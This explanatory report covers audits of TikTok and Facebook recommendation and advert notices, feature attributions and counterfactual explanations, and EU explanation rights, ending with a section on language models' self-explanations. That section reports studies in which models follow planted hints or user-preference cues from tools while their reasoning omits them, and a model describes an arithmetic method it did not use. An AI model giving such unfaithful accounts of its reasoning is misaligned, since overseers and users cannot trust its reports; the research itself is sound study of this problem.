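The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen confidence and power, and 0.02 is the difference between the two rates.

This formula assumes that the videos are independent, as if each came from a different account. Videos in one feed aren't independent, because a recommender that has shown an account one gambling video is more likely to show it another. Statisticians measure this with a within-account correlation, which is 0 if the videos are unrelated and 1 if each feed is all gambling or has none. With *m* videos per account and a correlation of *ρ*, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

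1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 100 videos per account and a within-account correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 13,000 videos, or about 130 accounts.

Collecting more videos from each account does little to reduce the number of accounts needed. With 1,000 videos per account, the multiplier rises to almost 51, and each group needs about 112,000 videos from 112 accounts. The auditor would collect more than eight times as many videos to reduce each group by fewer than 20 accounts.

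Kaplan and colleagues compared methods within each run by pooling 200 videos from each of two accounts and treating all 400 as independent. If the correlation between videos from the same account was 0.05, the 400 videos carried about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the difference between 16% and 4.75% in the cooking test would no longer be statistically significant. The repeated runs are better evidence, because the button did better than skipping in all ten runs with a significant difference. If the two methods worked equally well, the chance of all ten differences favouring the button would be about 1 in 1,000. The relapses are less certain, because each one was found by comparing one account with one other.

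Some audits are much larger. *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) draws on 323 experiments in which accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia viewed a total of about 394,000 videos in a little over six months.

### Why findings age

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the code for another was no longer accessible. The accounts in one audit had followed a sports event held in the year of that audit, so nobody could repeat it exactly. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advert and one in twenty was a livestream, and the website's layout changed several times during the work.

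A 2022 study by Boeker and Urman found that following a creator influenced the feed most. But when the researchers ran their own version in early 2025, watching a video had the strongest influence, especially if the account watched it several times.

This doesn't prove that TikTok changed its algorithm, because the recommender may never have received the follows whose effect the researchers were trying to measure. After the audit, they used their right of access under the GDPR to request TikTok's data on their test accounts. The watch history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, whereas actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Other auditors could make the same request to check that the platform registered what their accounts did.

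The choice of measure also affects how similar feeds appear. In one comparison, the feeds of accounts with the same location and behaviour were 25–38% similar by one hashtag measure and 80–90% similar by a looser one. An auditor who switched measures from one year to the next could report a large change in a feed that had stayed the same.

### Data from real users, and AI models as auditors

A script that watches only cooking videos does not behave much like a real person. Researchers can instead ask real users for their data, which users can obtain from the platform with a GDPR request. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the histories of 347 TikTok users, who had viewed 4.9 million different videos. It estimates that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos a user received reflected that user's interests. Masood, Kannan and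 colleagues (2025) combine donated TikTok data with an analysis of the videos themselves.

Donated data show what people saw, but not what they would have seen if they had behaved differently. Vombatkere and colleagues counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the user had recently liked, but the user might have received the same video anyway. The people who donate may also be unusual. Researchers could not get descriptive data for about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos, because someone had already deleted them or made the account private.

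Both methods require labelling many videos, and researchers increasingly use AI models to do it. Kaplan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label each video from its description, hashtags and creator profile. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 95% of the time, but it missed 21% of the cooking videos. If it missed as many in the feeds, the true share of cooking videos in the first phase was closer to 54% than to the measured 44.5%. The errors also affected the accounts' behaviour, because an account skipped any cooking video the model failed to recognise.

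Newer tools can process the video as well as the text. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) used such tools to audit TikTok. Accounts with an interest in food or beauty care got more and more similar videos, but the researchers found no escalation to extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health.

AI can also control the accounts. Le (2025) describes AutoLike, a program that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking a video, will steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic or mood. This is a quick way to find out how bad a feed can get, but it doesn't measure how often feeds get that bad for ordinary users, who aren't trying to reach the worst content.

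### Checking the notices

TikTok's share menu has an option called "Why this video?", which opens a list of possible reasons. According to Social Media Today, TikTok hedges by saying the reasons "may include" those listed.

Automated accounts are useful for checking these reasons because the auditor knows everything the account has done. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared TikTok's notices with what the test accounts had actually done. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, although the account had never commented on anything. Some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

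This check can only catch reasons that contradict the account's history. If an account has watched cooking videos and is shown another with the notice "You watched similar videos", the notice passes, even if the recommender chose the video because it was popular that day. The share of notices that give the wrong reason for a recommendation could therefore be higher than the share this check finds.

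#### Adverts on Facebook, 2018 and 2024

Researchers can test explanations of adverts more thoroughly by buying the adverts themselves, because they then know exactly whom they asked to reach. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues ran 96 campaigns that reached people who had installed their browser extension, and compared the targeting with Facebook's explanations (*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*).

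The researchers found the explanations incomplete. In 79 experiments, they targeted ads using two or three attributes at once, and Facebook never named more than one. Among attributes of the same type, it named the most common one. For example, when they targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. An advertiser could apparently hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one.

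Facebook's explanations could also mislead. In 65 experiments the researchers specified no location, but Facebook still told users that the advertiser might want to reach people where they lived. Like TikTok, Facebook hedged by saying there "may be" other reasons.

Since then, Meta has encouraged advertisers to let its AI choose the audience. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) covers 3,868 Facebook adverts collected from 201 people. For 67% of the local adverts, such as adverts for events in a particular town, the explanation gave only generic criteria like being an adult in the United States. These were probably accurate, but hundreds of millions of people meet them, so they don't explain why a specific person saw the advert.

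The same study tested Facebook's "See less" setting for adverts about parenting and weight control and concluded, on weaker evidence, that it was ineffective. The share of parenting adverts fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who used the setting, and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among those who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 46 people had used the setting for parenting and each participant supplied at most 22 adverts, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

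#### Four platforms in 2026

The most recent comparison, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 48,511 advert explanations that a browser extension had collected from users in Germany. It counted an explanation as precise if it gave an actual value, such as "aged 18–24", instead of only naming the attribute, such as "your age". Of the explanations on Instagram, 99.6% were precise, compared with 98.6% on Facebook, 77% on X and about 1% on YouTube.

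Because a precise explanation can still be wrong, the researchers tested whether YouTube's explanations were accurate by entering the same 60 searches from four profiles with different privacy settings. Eleven adverts appeared on all four profiles. YouTube cited search terms as a reason only for the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on. For the other three, it cited only the time of day and their general location. YouTube seems to have used the search terms for all four profiles but disclosed this to only one. However, the researchers hadn't bought these adverts, so they couldn't rule out that the other profiles got them for a different reason.

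### How a notice can differ from the ranking

A ranking model outputs only numbers, so the platform needs a second program to pick the sentence shown in a "Why this video" notice. This program can go wrong even when the ranking works as intended.

The second program may choose reasons that fit the video (many viewers commented on similar ones) without properly checking them against the user's history. That could explain TikTok's error about comments, but it is a guess, because TikTok hasn't published how it generates the notices.

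The program may also describe only one stage of the process. Andreou and colleagues separate Facebook advertising into three stages: Facebook infers facts about its users, an advertiser selects an audience, and an auction matches adverts to individuals. Their study did not cover explanations of the auction, which would have to account for every competing advertiser. When advertisers let Meta's AI choose the audience, a notice that lists the advertiser's choices contains almost no information.

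The reasons a platform gives may come from a different AI model than the one that chose the content. In 2023 Meta added a list of the user's past activity to its advert explanations. According to Castleman and Korolova, the list comes from machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the adverts. Similar models can give nearly the same scores while relying on different inputs, so the listed activity may not be what led to the advert being shown.

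A platform could test a notice by rerunning the ranking model without the action the notice cites. Outsiders can approximate this by comparing the feeds of cloned accounts that differ in one action, such as following a creator. But the cloning method so far copies only watch history. Because feeds also vary at random, the method can test a type of reason across many videos, but testing the reason for one video requires access to the model. With that access, methods such as Shapley values can divide the video's score among the model's inputs.

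### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act requires more specific explanations for adverts than for ordinary recommendations. Under Article 26, a platform must give users meaningful information about the main parameters behind each advert when they see it. For recommendations, Article 27 requires only a general description of the recommender system in the terms and conditions. The platform must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options for changing them. If it offers several versions of the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily.

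Article 27 therefore doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of why they were shown a particular video. It doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weightings either, so X went beyond it by publishing the ones in its ranking code. TikTok could remove "Why this video?" and still comply, provided its terms described the system adequately.

Article 37 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have an independent audit every year. The auditors can request internal data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. They give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and the platform has to publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024, many from large accounting firms. These auditors have far better access than anyone testing with automated accounts, but the platform chooses and pays them.

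Since 29 October 2025, Article 40 has let researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections. In principle, they could obtain the scores and rejected candidate videos that tests with automated accounts can't reveal. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if granting it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

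A separate provision, Article 40(12), covers data that are already public. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) also permits automated accounts for research on systemic risks, even where a platform's terms forbid them. That is debatable, because the provision doesn't mention such accounts, and a personalised feed isn't obviously public. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and another fifteen afterwards, and the bans came so quickly that they had to drop Italy from the audit. They want platforms to exempt legitimate research, but a platform that knew which accounts belonged to auditors could show those accounts a better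 feed.

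## Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

A platform with access to its own model can compute an explanation instead of choosing one that seems to fit. A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a share of the model's score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Software can compute either by running the model on altered copies of the input and comparing the scores, even if nobody can follow the model's internal calculations.

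Suppose the marketplace's fraud classifier uses only two features. It treats an account as new for its first 30 days, and a price as low if it is less than half the market price. These are its scores:

| Account | Price | Score | Result with a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal | 0.10 | Stays up |
| New | Normal | 0.20 | Stays up |
| Old | Low | 0.30 | Stays up |
| New | Low (the camera) | 0.90 | Removed |

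A new account adds 0.10 to the score of a normally priced listing but 0.60 to the score of a cheap one, so there is more than one way to calculate how much of the camera's 0.90 score came from the age of the account.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. When the method is applied to a model, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The software starts with an ordinary listing, replaces its features one at a time with those of the camera listing, and records how much each replacement changes the score. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

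| Order | Account age adds | Low price adds |
|---|---|---|
| Account age first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Price first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For a model with *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only that group has the camera's values. The last bracket is how much the score changes when feature *i* joins the group, and the factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before feature *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half.

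The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the camera's score and the ordinary listing's. (The threshold is also 0.80, but only by coincidence.) *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists this equality as one of four properties. The other three are that features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets a share of zero, and if two models are added together, their shares add up too. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

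A feature's share of a score can differ from how much the score would change if that feature changed. Here, a normal price would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.20, though a seller who reads that the low price contributed 0.45 might expect it to fall only to 0.45.

SHAP, the best-known software for these calculations, dates from 2017. A classifier with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible combinations (2³⁰), so such software often estimates the shares from a sample of them.

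#### The choice of comparison

The shares of 0.35 and 0.45 come from comparing the camera listing with one from an old account at a normal price, and they would change with a different comparison listing.

| Comparison | Its score | Account age's share | Low price's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old account, normal price | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| New account, normal price | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Old account, low price | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
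| 80% old and 20% new accounts, all at normal prices | 0.12 on average | 0.28 | 0.50 |

If the comparison seller also has a new account, the low price gets all 0.70 and the account's age gets none. The classifier, the camera and the decision are the same in every row. Each row correctly explains why the camera scored higher than the comparison in that row, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states the comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions and says the comparison data determine which one applies.

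The software also needs a rule for filling in the features outside the group *S*. The usual rule takes their values from the comparison listings regardless of the camera's other features. An alternative uses only listings that match the camera on the features in the group. The alternative can give a share to a feature the classifier never uses, such as the seller's postcode, if listings from that postcode tend to come from new accounts.

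### LIME, and why methods disagree

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input, such as a listing. It runs the model on altered copies of the listing and finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the resulting scores. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

For the camera, only four copies are possible. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives 0.35 to account age and 0.45 to the low price, the same as the Shapley values. If a copy's weight halves for each feature that differs from the camera's, the results are 0.43 and 0.53. If altered copies have almost no weight, the results approach 0.60 and 0.70, which are the drops in score from changing one feature alone. All three pairs of numbers correctly summarise the same four scores.

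*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model near one input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and in how they measure the approximation's error.

People who use these methods at work often find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen them disagree. They expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and the direction of their effects, though not on the exact numbers. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the person either relied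 on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle the conflict.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that a disagreement between two of them is informative only if both use the same comparison data and the same rule for altering inputs. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The camera's numbers support this argument, since 0.35 and 0.60 are both correct for account age. But the argument doesn't show which number the marketplace should send the seller. Agreement between methods wouldn't show this either, because two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes.

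Small technical choices can also change an attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed but grouped one of its inputs, age, into ranges before computing the explanations. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP values changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's results shifted less relative to their size, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers reran it.

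### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose two classifiers score listings on price alone. Both give 0.90 to a camera at €150, and both average 0.10 across the marketplace. Since price is the only feature, its share is the full difference, 0.80, for both classifiers. At €160, one gives the camera 0.70 and the other gives it 0.95. The seller can't tell from the share whether adding €10 would raise or lower the score.

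In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the problem is general. Their main theorem, published in the journal PNAS in 2024, covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the comparison average. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

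Suppose the seller uses a share to decide whether a slightly higher price would raise or lower the score. Let *p* be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when the score would rise, and *q* the guaranteed chance when it would fall. The theorem states that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

for any way of reading the shares. A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary smoothly around its current value, and some of the comparison data must lie outside that range. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the listing with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models and the camera's classifier, which has two yes-or-no features, don't.

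The guarantee also has to hold for every model of that type, including ones nobody would train. Shares could still be useful for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small neural networks on five sets of tabular data and larger ones on three sets of images. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, though not on images. The tests didn't include the decision-tree models that companies often use for fraud.

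Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For a model with ten features whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect an important sensitivity more than 90% of the time. A small fraud classifier could complete those runs in seconds. The marketplace needs only one run to answer the seller's question about a price of €160.

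#### Simple models and retrained models

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other inputs more than the score alone does. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can make an exception for any tiny group of listings. They become informative if the tree's depth is limited. A tree that applies at most five yes-or-no tests to each listing has no more than 32 outcomes, so each fact about it rules out many possibilities. The seller would need to know about the limit, which the marketplace could disclose without revealing the tree.

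Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine how retraining a model affects the ranking of its features by importance. If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, chance in training may determine which one the model mainly relies on. They prove that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the averaged ranking leaves equally important features tied.

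These results concern overall rankings of features, not explanations of single decisions. Averaging would suit a marketplace that wants to describe its fraud detection in general, but not the camera's notice, because only one of the 25 models, version 7.3, made that decision. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are also wrong to say that the earlier theorem shows the two can't coexist.

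#### Explaining the removal instead of the score

The Shapley values above divide up the score, but the seller wants an explanation of the removal. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that standard SHAP scores can mislead people, but that a better definition of *v* would fix this. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a definition that starts from groups of features guaranteeing the decision.

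In a simple version for the camera listing, *v* is 1 if a group of features is enough for removal whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. Neither a new account nor a low price is enough alone, but both together are, so each gets a share of one half. The difference between 0.35 and 0.45 disappears because it didn't affect whether the listing came down.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In the strict definition, this is the smallest change that flips the result. If *x* is the listing and *c*(*x*) is the decision, the software looks for the smallest change *u* such that

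*c*(*x* + *u*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

For the camera, changing either feature is enough to change the decision, so there are two true counterfactual explanations. The score would have been 0.30 if the account had been at least 30 days old, and 0.20 if the price had been at least €300, half the market price of €600.

Which change is smaller depends on how the software compares days with euros. The seller's account is 26 days too young and the price is €150 too low. If a day counts as much as €10, the 26 days equal €260, so the software recommends a higher price. If a day counts as much as €5, they equal €130, so it recommends waiting. Someone at the marketplace has to choose the scale or decide to show both explanations.

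A third counterfactual is that if the market price on file had been €300 or less, €150 would not have counted as low, and the camera would have stayed up. This is the most useful explanation for a seller who knows that €600 is the price of a newer model. The software won't find it if its designers let it change only the seller's own choices.

#### Advice that people can't use

The seller can't make the account older by the weekend. Raising the price to €300 is possible, but nobody will pay that for a camera worth about €200. Designers can restrict counterfactuals to changes a person could realistically make, but this may hide the reason the person would most want to dispute. If a lender's model would have approved an applicant had they been ten years younger, the applicant can't act on that, but it may be evidence of discrimination.

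Advice about what to do next therefore differs from grounds for disputing a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting a decision aims to change something that has already happened. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting decisions. That seems right for "raise your price to €300", which takes the rule and the data as given. It is less convincing for the counterfactual about the market price, which points directly to the mistake.

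#### Advice that expires

Suppose the seller waits 26 days and lists the camera again. By then, the marketplace has switched to a version that treats accounts as new for 60 days, and it removes the listing again. The explanation was true of version 7.3, but the seller reasonably took it as advice about the future.

The marketplace could honour its advice for a fixed period by recording it in the decision log and applying the old limits to sellers who follow it. But fraudsters would receive the same promise. They will ask for €300 once they learn that it is enough, and the marketplace will then have good reason to change the model. More modestly, the marketplace could put an expiry date on the advice or say that it may not hold after an update.

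#### Stating what follows from an explanation

Advice can also fail while the model stays the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who has $4,000 in the bank and learns that $14,000 would have secured a loan. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false, and she can't tell from the explanation whether it is.

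The proposed remedy is a card that states how far the explanation applies. In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount would also work, that the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a current account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the result. The lender can work out these conditions because it has the model.

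Günther and colleagues also design a card for SHAP, aimed at a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. In one of their examples, the predicted risk falls when only a patient's age increases, but a chart of SHAP values for similar patients rises with age. The two differ because changing the age also alters the SHAP values of other features. A doctor who saw only the chart might wrongly conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at an older age. The card shows how the prediction itself changes with age, so the doctor can see when the chart is misleading. The problem doesn't arise for additive models, because each feature contributes a separate amount and changes in its SHAP value exactly match changes in the prediction.

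No published study has tested the cards with loan applicants or doctors yet. The cards would also make a notice much longer, especially for a model with dozens of features.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so a shorter one must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate. She argued that a carefully built readable model often does as well when the data are a table of meaningful features.

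In the camera example, one rule reproduces all the classifier's decisions: remove a listing if the account is less than 30 days old and the price is less than half the market price. The marketplace could put this rule in the notice without needing a comparison listing or a scale for comparing days with euros.

The most common reply to Rudin's argument is that complex models are sometimes more accurate, particularly for images and text. No short rule can recognise a stolen photograph, for example. Even with tabular data, a marketplace might find that its readable model catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and a complex one catches 930, while both remove the same number of honest listings. It would then have to weigh catching 30 more frauds against sending clearer notices. Rudin's argument is a good reason to run this comparison before choosing the complex model.

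A readable model makes it easier for staff to write accurate notices and decide appeals, even if the platform keeps it secret so that fraudsters can't exploit its rules.

An explanation can also be useful without describing the whole model. The statement that the camera listing would have stayed up if the price had been €300 covers only one alternative, but it is exactly true, and an auditor can confirm it with a single rerun. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that explanations computed after the event can't support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning. A confirmed counterfactual has a precise relationship to the model's decision, even though it doesn't describe the steps that led to it.

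Günther and colleagues (2025) partly support Rudin. They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every input only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. But their idea of simplicity is broader than Rudin's. It includes models with limited depth, or with a score that never changes abruptly, and these can still be too long for anyone to read.

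### The legal right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union established what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The assessment firm later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

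The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used, so that she could contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the result she received differed from the one that had led to the refusal, the firm had to explain how it had reached the latter.

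The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't use the term or require any particular method.

Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The marketplace could therefore have to show an authority its threshold of 0.80 even if the seller never learns it.

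The right covers only fully automated decisions, and the removal of one camera listing may be too minor to qualify. The phone contract was also worth little, which helps the seller's case, but nobody had asked the Court whether the refusal was significant enough. A seller who makes a living on the marketplace would have a much stronger case if their account were closed.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

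The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the current form of a separate right to an explanation under the AI Act. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

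This right doesn't help the camera's seller, because the fraud classifier isn't on the list. It could help a buyer if the marketplace used a credit score to refuse them payment in instalments. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the buyer would rely on the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated. If a member of staff made the final decision, the GDPR right might not apply, and the buyer could use Article 86 instead.

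Article 86 doesn't define a meaningful explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. It also argues that explanations should reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight. Feature attributions and counterfactuals don't contain that information, so it would have to come from the decision log or the company's documentation.

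### Which explanations could meet the standard

The words "actually applied" bear on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* cites a 2017 argument that legal rights to an explanation offer weak protection because they don't require such faithfulness. That argument is harder to maintain for the GDPR since the Court's ruling. A plausible story about stolen photographs would not describe the procedure that the marketplace actually applied to the camera.

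| Explanation | What the seller might read | How it compares with the Court's standard |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full formula | Several pages of mathematics | Not enough by itself |
| Shapley values | "Low price 0.45, new account 0.35" | Names the data used, but needs the comparison and doesn't tell the seller what would have changed the result |
| LIME | "Low price 0.53, new account 0.43" | Has the same gaps, and may change if someone runs it again |
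| Counterfactuals | "The listing would have stayed up at €300, or with an account 30 days old" | Closest to what the Court suggested might be enough |
| A readable rule | "We remove cheap listings from new accounts", with both limits | States the procedure itself, if the marketplace really uses that rule |

A good notice could give the values the classifier used, including the market price of €600, state that the new account and the low price led to the removal only in combination, and list each change that would by itself have kept the camera on sale. For a model with hundreds of features, the marketplace would have to choose a few changes to list, and could leave out the one that mattered to the seller.

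A model's owner can also make attributions and counterfactuals misleading on purpose, and outsiders may find this hard to detect. The seller cannot rerun version 7.3, so an authority or auditor with access to the model would have to check the marketplace's claims.

A faithful explanation doesn't show that the rule is reasonable. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on, and that lenders should have to justify their decisions instead. For the camera, a justification might be that 80 of every 100 cheap listings from new accounts turn out to be frauds. The marketplace would have to get that figure by finding out what happened after earlier sales, since rerunning the classifier wouldn't provide it. But the listings it removed have no sales to check.

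## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

Explaining a decision with Shapley values or counterfactuals requires running the model many times and turning the numbers into a sentence. If the marketplace replaced its fraud classifier with a language model, staff could instead ask the model why it removed the camera. The answer would be a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. Users can also ask a shopping agent why it chose a particular shop.

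### Why the answer is new text

A language model computes each token from all the text before it. For the camera, that text contains the listing, the account's details and the marketplace's policy, and the model writes "remove". When someone asks why, the software adds the question to the end of the text and the model continues from there. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the two steps with a pair of equations, which in simplified notation are

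*Y* = *f*(*X*, *U*₁) and *Z* = *g*(*X*, *Y*, *U*₂)

*X* is the prompt, *Y* is the decision and *Z* is the explanation. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are unobserved influences, such as tendencies learned in training or randomness in the choice of tokens. The explanation depends on the decision, but it may not mention the influences in *U*₁. The model might remove the camera listing because the title includes "quick sale", then write that the photographs look stolen.

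Self-explanations can be accurate. While writing one, the model can use intermediate numbers it computed from earlier text, including those that led to the decision. It can also be right without using them. Low-priced listings from new accounts are often frauds, so a model that names those two features will often be correct from general knowledge alone. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore requires a trustworthy self-report both to match the model's behaviour and to arise from the process it describes. The paper suggests that a model whose report meets only the first requirement may be a "correct confabulator".

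Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning could be part of what causes the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it. But the model still has access to the whole prompt, so something in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong. The models' explanations generally rationalised the answer and didn't mention the pattern, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

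In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test on models that write out their reasoning, planting six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) has since extended such tests to a wider range of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

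Another Anthropic study from 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it.

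#### Preferences that agents find for themselves

Anyone who reads the conversation can see a hint in the user's question, but a shopping agent also reads emails, notes and browsing history through its tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of a preference affects what a model's reasoning discloses. Fifteen open-weight models received questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a summary or raw material, such as an email chain. It appeared with the same wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call.

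Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the evidence arrived. When the preference came from a tool, the reasoning behind those answers was less likely to state a decision to tailor the response. This was true of all 15 models, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Such statements were also less common when the evidence was raw material rather than a summary.

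The share of all answers that follow a preference without disclosing it is

undisclosed = followed × (1 − disclosed)

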